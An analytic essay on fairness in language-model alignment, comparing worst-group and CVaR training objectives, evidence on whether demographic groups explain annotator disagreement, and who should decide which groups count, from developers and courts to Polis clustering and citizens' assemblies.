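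The algorithm instead keeps a "specialist" for each group, which is a mix of answers aimed at that group, and gives each specialist a weight. A user gets a weighted blend of the specialists for all the groups they belong to. When the user compares two answers, the algorithm updates each of those specialists and its weight, so one comparison from an old rural person updates the specialists for both old people and rural people. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. A developer can therefore add many large groups with few extra comparisons, while halving the size of the smallest group doubles the number needed.

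With enough data, no group's distortion exceeds

(b/2) × (e^b + 1) / (e^b − 1)

where b measures how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. The limit is 1.31 at b = 2 and 2.07 at b = 4. It gets worse as choices become more reliable because somebody who always picks their favourite reveals nothing about how strongly they prefer it. The limit also assumes that b is the same for everyone, so differences in how carefully groups choose remain a problem. A group whose members nearly all share a favourite answer can do much better than the limit, with a distortion close to 1, if the penalty for straying from the reference policy allows that answer.

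The coffee experiment compared six overlapping groups. One contained everybody, and the others were based on age, expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Serving the four coffees at random gave an average worst-group distortion of 1.12. The groupwise method did slightly better, at 1.08, while two trained methods that gave everybody the same mix both did worse than random serving. Training for the population as a whole raised average welfare but left the worst-served group further below its benchmark than no training did.

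In a second test, a language model played sixteen kinds of person and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The groupwise method's worst distortion was 1.07, compared with 1.35 and 1.36 for the shared mixes. Random answers did worst here, at 1.74, partly because two of the six explanations were factually wrong.

The approach removes the conflict between age and region when applied to models A, B and C. Suppose the system can tell young users from old ones and gives each age group the model with the highest average for that group. Young people get A and old people get B, so the four original groups receive 8, 8, 8 and 4. If the system distinguishes urban from rural users instead, urban people get B and rural people get A. The four groups again receive 8, 8, 8 and 4, so each person gets the same result under either grouping.

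Neither version helps old rural people, who could have had 5. Listing all four broad groups (young, old, urban and rural) wouldn't guarantee them more, because each of those groups already does as well as it would under its best single model. Old rural people are protected only if somebody lists them as a separate group. In the coffee study, Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups by judgement after looking at a reserved sample of about a tenth of the ratings. The system must also know which groups each user belongs to, both in training and in use.

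Mo and colleagues try to extend protection to groups that nobody listed. They treat the observed groups as a sample from a wider population of groups, and they aim to limit regret for unobserved groups that the observed ones can approximate. This is plausible for their data from hundreds of kidney transplant centres, since a new centre will probably resemble some of the existing ones. Data from only two age groups would be much less useful for protecting old rural people. Somebody also has to decide which wider population the groups represent.

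### Objectives that name no groups

A developer can avoid drawing group boundaries by protecting the worst-served fraction of individuals, whoever they are. The score is the average reward among the fraction α of people with the lowest rewards, and is called conditional value at risk (CVaR) in finance. It is the ordinary average when α is 100% and becomes individual maximin when α is small enough to cover only one person.

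CVaR is the average reward of the share α of the population with the lowest rewards. No group containing at least that share of the population can have a lower average, so CVaR is a worst-group objective over all groups of that size or larger, including groups that no survey question would pick out. In the age-and-region example, if rewards are the same within each of the four original groups, C wins when α is below two thirds, and A and B tie for first place above that.

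Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues developed a related method in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018). They worried that people whom a model serves badly would stop using it and so disappear from later training data, making the model even worse for people like them. Their method minimises the worst average loss over all populations similar enough to the observed one. This limits the average loss of any group larger than a chosen size, even though the developer doesn't know who belongs to it.

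Group averages cancel out much of the noise in individual measurements, and an objective without groups loses that benefit. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally satisfied annotators, suppose each has one measurement with variance 1. With ten groups, the lowest group average is 0.15 below the annotators' true satisfaction. The average of the lowest 10% of individuals is 1.75 below it, and recruiting more annotators doesn't reduce this gap. The developer would need more measurements from each person, and even 100 each would leave a gap of about 0.18. Training would concentrate on the people with the lowest measurements, who may have nothing in common except bad luck or careless clicking.

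*Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) uses CVaR differently, to test a model on many named groups. Reliably measuring the largest gap among them takes an impractically large sample, so the paper averages over the groups with the largest gaps instead. With a suitable way of sampling, the amount of test data needed then no longer depends on the number of groups. The guarantee is weaker, because the average can hide one very badly treated group. The developer also still has to name the groups.

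With CVaR over individuals, the developer still has to choose α and decide how to measure each person's reward. CVaR also treats people as interchangeable. A and B tie at every α because each gives half the population 8 and the other half 4, even though the people who get 4 are old under A and rural under B. If rural people already had worse access to doctors, a developer might have good reason to prefer A, but would have to specify rural people as a group to act on that preference.

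## Do the groups in use match how people disagree?

Worst-group objectives protect group averages, so they help badly served people only if those people are concentrated in particular groups. Developers can take groups from demographic surveys, look for clusters in annotators' choices, or ask people which communities they belong to. Most of the research concerns demographic categories, and it finds that people in the same category disagree with each other almost as often as with outsiders.

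### What a group average conceals

Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group call a chatbot's answer unsafe. The majorities are on opposite sides, but two people from the same group agree 52% of the time, compared with 48% for two people from different groups. The difference between the groups accounts for only 4% of the variance in the labels (0.1² = 0.01 out of 0.25). Treating a group's average as a description of its individual members is known as the ecological fallacy.

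Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, estimated how much of the variation in labels demographic attributes explain in three datasets where several people had labelled each text. No single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in D3CODE (social media posts), 2.6% in POPQUORN (Reddit comments) or 1.7% in DICES (conversations with a chatbot). Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than annotators from different groups.

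These are labels of offensiveness or safety, and satisfaction with a model could follow a different pattern. If it followed the same one, a worst-group objective would miss most of the inequality between people. Suppose satisfaction is normally distributed with the same spread in each of two equally large groups, and group membership accounts for 6.2% of its variation. The worse-off group's average is then 0.25 standard deviations below the population average. The worst-served tenth of individuals average about 1.75 standard deviations below the population average, and 28% of them belong to the better-off group.

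### Which groups hold together?

Some combinations of attributes matter more than any single one. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, looked for such combinations in two of the same collections: DICES-350, in which 104 US raters judged the safety of 350 conversations, and D3CODE (then called D3), in which 4,309 people from 21 countries judged 4,554 posts. The raters reported their own demographics.

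The study measured agreement within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The study then divided each group's alpha by a similar measure of agreement between the group and everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders.

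| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES: White | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| DICES: White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| DICES: White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| DICES: Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |
| D3: Sinosphere | 540 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.00 |
| D3: Sinosphere, aged 30–50 | 228 | 0.033 | 0.082 | 0.41 |
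| D3: Sinosphere, over 50 | 104 | 0.137 | 0.061 | 2.23 |

Neither age nor gender alone had a significant ratio in DICES. White raters as a whole don't look like a distinct group either, but the men among them agreed with each other unusually often, mainly because they tended to call conversations safe. The Sinosphere, the study's name for a region of East Asian countries, had a ratio of 1.00 overall, but there was a similar split by age within it. Region mattered more in D3 than race did in DICES, and six of the eight regions had ratios significantly above 1 before correction for the number of tests.

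A group can have a high ratio even if its members agree on little. The nine White men still disagreed with each other 78% as often as they would have by chance. Among people over 50 in the Sinosphere, the ratio was high partly because they agreed so little with outsiders. The White men's ratio was the only one in DICES that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it is based on nine people.

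Prabhakaran and colleagues tested significance by shuffling the demographic profiles among the raters, which keeps each person's labels together. This matters when a few people supply many labels. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), 34 crowd workers labelled posts about US elections in about 3,000 assignments. The strongest demographic association, between political ideology and labelling a post as speculation, had a Cramér's V of 0.27, equivalent to about 7% of the variation in a yes-or-no label. The study used a chi-squared test, which normally treats every assignment as independent. With only 34 workers, two or three unusual ones could create an apparent political difference.

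How much demographics matter also depends on the task. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that demographics influence judgements on socially charged subjects but don't consistently explain disagreement about, for example, whether two words have similar meanings. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a weak demographic signal in DICES and a strong one, especially for age, in a large collection of toxicity ratings.

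### Predicting what one person will say

Even when a group is strongly associated with certain ratings, knowing a person's group may not help predict that person's ratings. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), using 5,002 US annotators from the same toxicity collection. Their basic model learned from each annotator's own past labels. They then added a component shared by everyone in the same demographic group and, as a control, repeated this with people assigned to groups at random.

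Prediction scores for women were 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with gender groups and 62.4 with random groups. For men they were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. The researchers also tested age, education and sexual orientation, and found no significant improvement from using real groups. The test was demanding because the model already had information about each individual. The test also used one attribute at a time, so it could miss effects of combined attributes like those in the DICES results.

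In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared how well demographic and individual information predict a person's labels. They trained Llama 3 8B, an open language model, on 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators, who judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. For annotators in the training data, adding age, gender, race and education improved predictions on new texts, but adding an arbitrary identification number for each annotator improved them much more. For new annotators, demographics barely improved predictions.

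Demographics improved predictions mainly for annotators whose combination of attributes was unique in the data, so that their profile identified them individually. The model could learn these annotators' habits and use them to predict their labels on new texts, which suggests that much of the disagreement within groups isn't random.

Wang and colleagues argue that such tests underestimate how much demographics matter, because individual variation hides small differences between groups. If one person's label has a random variance of 0.2, the average of 50 people's labels has a variance of only 0.004. An improvement of 0.005 in a model's squared error would be hard to notice in the first case and easy in the second. They compared models given only the text with models also given the annotator's profile, some of which had to reason explicitly about how the profile might matter.

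| Measure | Text only | Profile | Profile and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy, prompted models | 58.7% | 58.9% | 58.8% |
| Individual accuracy, trained models | 58.3% | 58.0% | 56.5% |
| Error for group averages, prompted | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Error for group averages, trained | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.181 |
| Error for population averages, prompted | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
| Error for population averages, trained | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

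This is the best evidence for using demographic groups in a worst-group objective, which depends on group averages rather than predictions for individuals. But the improvement is largest for the whole population, where differences between groups should matter least, so part of it may be unrelated to those differences. A model given only the text has no information to distinguish one annotator from another, so its average answer for a text will tend to be close to 0 or 1. Adding profiles makes its answers vary, which can bring the average closer to the true share even if the profiles contain no useful information. Testing random profiles, like the random groups in the 2023 toxicity test, would show how much of the improvement comes from this variation.

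### Effects on individuals and group averages

Preference data has the same problem. PRISM, a 2024 dataset by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, links the survey profiles of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their ratings of chatbot answers. Participants wrote their own prompts, so a difference between two groups' ratings may reflect what they asked about as well as what they like. Community Alignment contains over 200,000 choices by more than 3,000 people in five countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues released it with *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), partly because standard ways of collecting preferences cannot reveal some of people's preferences.

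Wojtowicz and colleagues used Community Alignment to estimate how each annotator's participation affects every other annotator. The effect of person n on person m is m's welfare when the training data includes n, minus m's welfare when it doesn't. They charted these effects for a sample of 100 people and compared them with averages over demographic groups.

Averaging can hide large effects. If five members of a group each raise someone's welfare by 3 units and five others each lower it by 3, the group's average effect is zero. A developer who saw only the average would conclude that the group makes no difference to that person. Wojtowicz and colleagues make their comparison visually and do not report how much of the individual variation the group averages capture.

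Some of that variation is also noise. Estimates from separate halves of the data have a correlation of 0.39. After the usual correction for using only half the data, the reliability of the full estimates is about 0.56, so roughly 44% of their variation would be noise. Averaging over a group reduces this noise but also hides real differences between its members.

### When technical choices matter more than the group

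Even when groups differ, how a developer handles disagreement can affect the model more than whose feedback it learns from. For the 2026 AAAI paper *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Participants rated answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, and disagreed about 85% of the answers.

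Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These figures come from an ordinal regression, which normally estimates odds. If they are differences in odds, the 18% difference would reduce a 50% chance of a high toxicity rating to about 45%. Agreement within groups was again low, with alphas for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44.

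Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models on different versions of the feedback. The table shows how much lower the models' toxicity scores were with the first option in each row than with the second.

| Comparison | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's feedback or men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point ratings or yes-or-no ratings | 0.044 |
| All individual ratings or the majority's rating | 0.084 |
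| Direct preference optimisation or group relative policy optimisation | 0.139 |

Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote had more than twice the effect of switching from men's to women's feedback. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well, though it leaves only one label per answer, as a majority vote does. The advantage over majority voting therefore can't come only from having more labels. This is a reason to doubt methods that represent each group by its most common choice, as Ramesh and colleagues did with countries' survey answers.

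The researchers varied the group and the technical choices in separate experiments, so the results don't show whether majority voting harms some groups more than others. GPT-4o-mini also scored the trained models' answers by a single standard, whereas a worst-group objective would need each group's own judgement of the answers. Models trained on White participants' feedback scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants' feedback, but this doesn't show which models Black users would prefer.

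### Are clusters any better?

If demographics predict preferences poorly, a developer could group people by their choices instead. The success of identification numbers in the 2025 experiments suggests that annotators' past choices contain information their demographics don't. Clusters should fit people's choices better than demographic groups do, but the algorithm picks them for that purpose, so a good fit doesn't show that they are real groups.

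A clustering algorithm returns as many clusters as the developer asks for, even when the population has no natural divisions. Suppose people's preference for long answers follows a normal distribution, with most people near the middle. Splitting them at the average gives two clusters that account for 64% of the variation, although there is no gap between them. The simulated users in the MaxMin-RLHF test were much easier to sort, because the researchers had created them from two different sets of instructions. Sorting those users perfectly is little evidence of how well clustering would describe annotators whose preferences vary gradually.

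People near the boundary may also change clusters when the developer collects new data. If two estimates of each person's preference have a correlation of 0.8, about 20% of people will be above the average on one estimate and below it on the other. Yet MaxMin-RLHF assigns each person to exactly one cluster, so people just above and just below the boundary count towards different reward models.

The clusters also depend on which questions annotators are asked. Suppose half of the annotators prefer long answers and half prefer short ones, and each half is evenly split between those who prefer a blunt tone and those who prefer a gentle one. Everyone follows their preferences 80% of the time. If 30 questions test length and 10 test tone, splitting people by length improves the fit three times as much as splitting them by tone, so an algorithm looking for two clusters will group them by preferred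 length. If the numbers are reversed, it will group the same people by tone. If none of the questions concern religion, the clusters can't show disagreement about it.

A developer can check for these problems by forming clusters from some of each person's choices and testing them on the rest, preferably choices about other topics. Random clusters of the same size would be a baseline. Even if the clusters are stable, the algorithm can't place new users until it has seen some of their choices. Members also usually don't know that their cluster exists, so they can't say whether its reward model represents them.

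*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its model turns each annotator's full demographic profile into a point on a map and moves annotators who label differently further apart. The maps show patterns for several demographic attributes, but some patterns are expected because the model builds the points from those attributes.

### Groups that people name themselves

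People could also say which groups matter to them. Raters in DICES and D3 reported their own demographics, but they chose from categories the researchers wrote. In D3, the 41 people who chose "Other" as their gender had an agreement ratio of 2.17, far higher than for men or women. But raters judged posts in batches, and if the batches were random, only about six pairs of these 41 people would have judged the same posts. "Other" may also combine people who wouldn't describe themselves as one group.

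*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) uses people's own statements about their hobbies, jobs, relationships and attitudes, as well as their demographics. This information could be more useful than a standard profile. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues in which attitudes directly related to the task mattered more than demographics. A self-chosen group also means something to its members. But two people who choose the same label may want different things from a language model, and we have much less evidence on these groups than on demographic ones.

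### Why demographic groups may still matter

A group can need protection even if its members' opinions have little in common. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Sap and colleagues that White annotators are, on average, more likely to label African-American Vernacular English as toxic. A filter trained on such labels could block harmless posts by people who speak that dialect, whether or not they agree with each other about what is offensive. Past exclusion can also be a reason to check how well a model serves a group, even if its members disagree.

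Groups can also disagree strongly on a few subjects even when the overall figures are low. The 2023 toxicity paper cites evidence that LGBTQ annotators tend to find content attacking their own group more toxic than other annotators do. Suppose two equally large groups differ by 50 percentage points in how often they label a comment toxic, but only on the 2% of comments that attack one of them. If the labels on every comment split evenly overall between toxic and non-toxic, group membership explains 25% of the variation on those comments but only 0.5% across the whole dataset.

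This is a good reason to measure harm by demographic group, but a weaker reason to treat a group's average preference as the view of its members. Even for measuring harm, choosing the right group isn't enough. If a model serves a group 50 points worse on 2% of prompts, the group's average over all prompts falls by only 1 point. A developer using a worst-group objective based on that average could easily overlook the problem, and would have to score those prompts separately to catch it.

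## Who should decide which groups count?

Ali and colleagues cite philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's 2024 distinction between choosing how to define a value such as fairness and choosing who gets to define it. A developer who adopts a worst-group objective has answered the first question with maximin, but someone still has to choose the groups. Developers could do this themselves or leave it to legislators and courts, the people affected, a clustering algorithm or a deliberative body.

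### Rawls on the least advantaged

Rawls (1999) faced the same problem in *A Theory of Justice*, because his difference principle requires identifying the least advantaged group. People can be divided endlessly into groups such as farmers, dairy farmers and wheat farmers, and he thought no theory could weigh all their claims. He therefore treated choosing which positions count as part of the theory of justice.

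The positions Rawls chose are "starting places", which shape people's prospects from birth. For the most part, each person holds two of them: equal citizenship, and a place in the distribution of income and wealth. Positions that people enter voluntarily don't count. Workers in an industry that can't survive without tariffs may lose from free trade, but that is no objection to it if free trade is better for equal citizens or for the least advantaged. Sex, race and culture count as further positions when a society gives people unequal basic rights on those grounds. Such inequalities would have to benefit the people with fewer rights and be acceptable from their standpoint. Rawls thought they seldom, if ever, benefit those people.

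Rawls found it harder to say who the least advantaged are. One test he suggests includes everybody with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker, or less. Another includes everybody with less than half the median income and wealth.

The choice between these tests can change which policy is best. Suppose five equally large classes earn 10, 18, 30, 50 and 90, and an unskilled worker earns 18. The unskilled-worker test picks out the two lowest classes, while the half-median test picks out only the lowest, because half the median is 15. One policy would raise the class earning 18 to 22, and another would raise the class earning 10 to 12. The first policy is better under the unskilled-worker test, because it brings the average of the two lowest classes to 16 rather than 15, but the second is better under the half-median test, because only it helps the lowest class. Rawls conceded that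 "a certain arbitrariness" seems impossible to avoid, and that philosophical argument must at some point give way to practical considerations.

In later work, Rawls stressed that the least advantaged are whoever has the lowest prospects under a given arrangement, and may be different people under another. In his view, they are never identifiable as women, say, or as members of one nation. In this respect his principle is closer to CVaR, which protects the worst-served fraction whoever is in it, than to maximin over a fixed list of demographic groups.

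Among a language model's users, first language and disability look like starting places, while a taste for short answers does not. Religion is harder to classify, since most people are born into one but can leave it. Rawls's way of finding the worst-off group is less useful to a developer. He doubted that people could agree on how to measure happiness, so he compared them by publicly observable goods such as income, whereas a reward model is meant to measure satisfaction.

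### Developers

Developers decide by default, because worst-group training can't start until somebody has defined the groups. The practical argument for leaving the choice to them is that they know what people use the model for, hold the data, and can correct a bad list of groups before the next training run, while a change in the law might take years.

Developers also have an interest in the result. As the example with age and region showed, a developer can make a favoured model look good by choosing the right grouping. Outsiders can't object to a list of groups they haven't seen. Even if the company publishes its list, they need each group's results under other groupings to show that the choice of groups matters.

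A developer can keep most of the control even when it consults the public. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who had to be able to read English. Participants ranked four answers to each of several prompts that the company had selected. A reasoning model also ranked the answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time.

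The researchers turned some of the remaining disagreements into proposed changes, concentrating on preferences that participants shared. They left disagreement among participants to future research, so a minority with different preferences would have been unlikely to get a proposal of its own. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and set the rest aside. The researchers did not check the final wording with participants. OpenAI lists most of these limits and released the data, so outsiders can look for disagreements it did not pursue.

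### Legislators and courts

Discrimination law provides lists of protected characteristics that no AI company wrote. In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and other federal statutes add disability, genetic information and age. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a longer, open-ended list that includes language, property, social origin and political opinion. The EU's employment directives are narrower, covering sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation.

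Even when both lists include the same characteristic, its boundaries can differ. US federal law protects workers from age discrimination only once they turn 40, while the EU directive protects workers of any age. A developer could use the American cutoff to divide people into two groups, but the EU directive has no such cutoff, so a developer who followed it would have to choose where to divide people by age.

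These laws also have a different purpose from a worst-group objective. They mostly forbid treating people worse because of a characteristic, and they protect men as well as women. They don't identify the worst-off group or give it priority.

Legal lists can miss people who belong to several groups, as can the fairness tests that Kearns and colleagues criticised. In 1976 a federal court in Missouri told five Black women who were suing General Motors that they could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not a combination of the two. Other courts have since accepted combined claims.

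People can challenge a legal category in court or campaign to change it, and a company can't simply ignore the outcome. This is a stronger form of challenge than the other options offer, but it is also the slowest, and it does little for groups too small or too new to have political influence.

To use these categories, a developer has to know who belongs to them, and privacy law restricts that information. EU law treats data about ethnicity, religion, political opinions, health, sexual orientation and some other matters as special categories that organisations may process only under certain conditions. Sex, age and income are not on that list. A developer who wants to avoid legal trouble may therefore group people by age and sex, and never find out whether the model serves a religious or ethnic minority badly.

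The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the rules on using sensitive data to look for bias. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the legal basis for processing such data, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *Article 4a*(1) of the EU AI Act now lets providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, process special categories of personal data "exceptionally" and only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that providers could not do this effectively with other data, including synthetic data. Two EU data protection bodies had asked for strict limits while the change was still a proposal, the National Law Review reported in January 2026.

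A general chat assistant is not automatically high-risk, so its developer can't assume that this provision applies. The provision also concerns bias, and a group that mildly dislikes a model's long answers has not necessarily suffered bias. Explicit consent is another possible legal basis, but it is more practical for a few thousand paid annotators than for millions of users. MaxMin-RLHF needs group information only about annotators, while methods that tell the model each user's group also need it about users.

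US federal policy could discourage developers from favouring particular groups, at least in models they sell to the government. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy: truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A 2025 memo from the White House budget office (OMB), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, explains how agencies should apply them. Under the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user requests or can readily see those judgements.

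Agencies had to put the principles into contracts for new models and, by March 2026, give their staff a way to report answers that violate them. They may also ask vendors about training methods and tests for political bias. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The memo doesn't mention worst-group training. An agency might see extra weight for a religious or political minority as an ideological judgement, while a developer could reply that averaging over the population also involves a judgement about whose preferences matter. Publishing the groups and their weights would probably help the developer's case, since the principle makes an exception for judgements that users can readily see. Enforcement may be weak in any case. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo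 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts too little scrutiny. The reporting channel is for agency staff, and the memo gives no equivalent right to members of the public whom the model serves badly.

### The people affected

People could instead name the communities they belong to. One argument for this is that those who suffer a harm are often the first to recognise it, as Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Deaf users might notice that a model's advice assumes everybody can make phone calls, which a developer who grouped people by age and sex would miss. Self-identification also lets people reject a description that doesn't fit them. Someone classified as Asian in a survey may think of herself mainly as a Tamil speaker or a nurse.

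Letting people describe their own identities doesn't remove the developer's discretion. If one person writes "Deaf", another "hard of hearing" and a third "disabled", somebody has to decide whether they form one group or three. Researchers can also collect people's own descriptions and then use only some of them. Ali and colleagues, for example, trained separate models on feedback from White and Black participants, but none for people with other ethnic identities.

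Some people would still be missing, perhaps because they weren't asked or didn't want to tell a company about their religion or sexuality. Others share a problem they have no name for, such as a way of writing that the model often misreads. Open self-identification also makes it easier to invent a group, so the developer would need some check on membership. A stricter check would protect better against fraud but reveal more about people's private lives.

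When people report which group they belong to, they can contest their classification by changing their answer, which they can't do with a cluster they don't know exists. It is less clear who may speak for the group as a whole. An organisation that represents a religious community may want to exclude dissenters, who could be the members the model serves worst.

### A clustering algorithm

Clustering seems to avoid these disputes because the groups come from people's own choices and no one has to disclose their ethnicity or religion. Polis, open-source software for collecting opinions online, is a well-documented example. Participants write short statements, and others vote to agree, disagree or pass. The software then forms opinion groups as follows (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*).

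1. It codes each vote as 1, −1 or 0 and replaces missing votes with the average vote on that statement. It drops anybody who voted on fewer than seven statements.
2. It places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together. Because missing votes pull people towards the centre, it multiplies their distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ the number that person voted on. For somebody who voted on a quarter of them, the factor is 2.
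3. It tries dividing the map into two, three, four and five clusters. It keeps the number with the best silhouette coefficient, which measures how similar people are to their own cluster compared with the others.

Each step involves decisions that participants didn't make. Small and colleagues call the minimum of seven votes somewhat arbitrary. There can be at most five opinion groups, however distinct a sixth might be, and using two dimensions can hide a disagreement that would only appear in a third. Participants supply most of the statements, so they have more influence over the topics than people answering a fixed survey. But organisers can add the first statements, and moderators can remove later ones.

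The paper also reports a bug in which the software treated statements that moderators had removed as if people had voted on them. This weakened the correction in step 2 in heavily moderated conversations. A participant looking at the finished groups could hardly have noticed it.

The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, says in *Opinion Groups* that no single method of grouping people is right. It says the clustering method Polis uses can find only limited kinds of pattern but is predictable and easy to interpret. It adds that organisers could define groups without an algorithm, using people's answers to a few statements chosen by hand.

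Polis uses the groups to find statements with broad support. Its group-aware consensus for a statement s is

GAC(s) = the product, over all groups g, of P(agree | g, s)

where P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a member of group g agrees with the statement. If 90% of one group and 80% of another agree, the score is 0.72. Each group counts equally whatever its size, so a large group can't outvote a small one.

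The score multiplies together each group's level of support, so it depends on how many groups there are. Suppose statement A has 90% support in each of two groups, while statement B has 100% support in one and 78% in the other. A wins, 0.81 to 0.78. Now suppose the clustering splits the group that fully supports B into two halves with the same views. A's score falls to 0.9³, or 0.73, while B's stays at 0.78, so B wins although nobody has changed a vote. Ranking statements by their lowest group's support would avoid this problem, because the lowest figures remain 90% for A and 78% for B.

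A statement's score also depends on how many members of each group have voted. Polis estimates a group's probability of agreement as (1 + votes to agree)/(2 + all votes), which pulls the estimate towards one half when there are few votes. If only three members of a group have voted on a statement and all agree, the estimate is 0.8, so the group lowers the statement's score despite supporting it unanimously.

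To contest the groups, people need the votes and the code so that they can rerun the clustering under different settings. Even if both are published, most participants would depend on an expert to do this for them.

### A deliberative body

Polis groups have already influenced a language model. Huang and colleagues describe a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 US adults what rules a chatbot should follow. They used the results to train a model with Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a written list of principles, and compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's own list.

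Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation. The Polis method divided the participants into two opinion groups. The researchers then selected statements in order of group-aware consensus, starting with the highest, until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's list. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85% support in each group. The paper's chart shows groups of 708 and 386 people, a total of 1,094, which is more than the 1,002 participants.

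The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not include race because the survey company's demographic tools didn't cover it. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter excluded people who know little about generative AI but may still be affected by it.

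*Alignment as Jurisprudence (2026)* calls the process a kind of majority rule, while Huang and colleagues say their consensus measure helps protect against the tyranny of the majority. Which description fits depends on how participants are clustered. Suppose 8% of participants reject a principle that everybody else accepts. If they are spread evenly over the two opinion groups, the principle scores 0.92², or 0.85, and passes easily, so they have almost no influence. If they form a third group, the score is close to 0 and the principle fails, which gives them a veto.

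The trained model showed less social bias than the comparison model on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and it did about as well in language and mathematics. Its answers to opinion surveys were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every US political group, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. The evaluations didn't compare how satisfied the two opinion groups were with the model, and broad agreement on a list of principles doesn't guarantee that a model trained on them serves both groups equally well.

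Participants in this project voted on each other's statements but didn't meet to discuss them, and they had no say in how the software grouped them. OpenAI's participants didn't choose groups either. A citizens' assembly could consider which groups should count. Organisers would draw members by lot, show them how different models serve different groups, and let them hear from people who thought the list of groups left them out.

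The case for an assembly chosen by lot is that its members have no product to sell and must give reasons to people who disagree. But drawing lots can miss small groups. An assembly of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. Organisers could reserve seats for such groups, but they would first have to decide which groups deserve a seat. They also choose the experts and the software, and these choices are not neutral. *Computing Consensus* (2026) argues that technologists who offer to save democracy with AI, including the makers of Polis, are also producing a particular idea of what democracy is. The assembly's decision is also only advice unless the developer has agreed in advance to follow it.

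### Before or after the results?

There is a good argument for fixing the group boundaries before anybody sees the results, whoever draws them. This stops the developer from picking groups that favour its model, and stops critics from trying groupings until one shows a disadvantage. If critics test 20 unrelated groupings of people whom a model serves equally well, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent injustice. Rawls also argues that people should agree in advance on the positions from which they will judge institutions, and then accept the consequences, because otherwise everybody can appeal to whichever narrow interest has just suffered.

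Nobody can list every group in advance. A developer who lists young, old, urban and rural people might discover only from the results that old rural people do badly. A model can also create groups that didn't exist before, such as people who use a new kind of hearing device that its advice doesn't cover. A fixed list would leave these people unprotected, and they would have had no chance to object when it was drawn up.

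A developer can let people challenge its list of groups without letting anybody pick groups to suit the results. It could publish the first list before training, with its reasons for the boundaries, the number of groups and the minimum size. A challenger would have to name a group, explain how to recognise its members, and describe the harm. The developer would test the claim on new data, because the data the challenger searched to find the group will exaggerate how badly off it is. If the claim held up, the group would join the list for the next training run.

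Someone other than the developer should judge these challenges. Very small groups also need a different kind of test, because a group of thirty people may never supply enough ratings to show statistically that a model fails them. For such a group, a few examples of dangerous medical advice could be enough to justify a correction.
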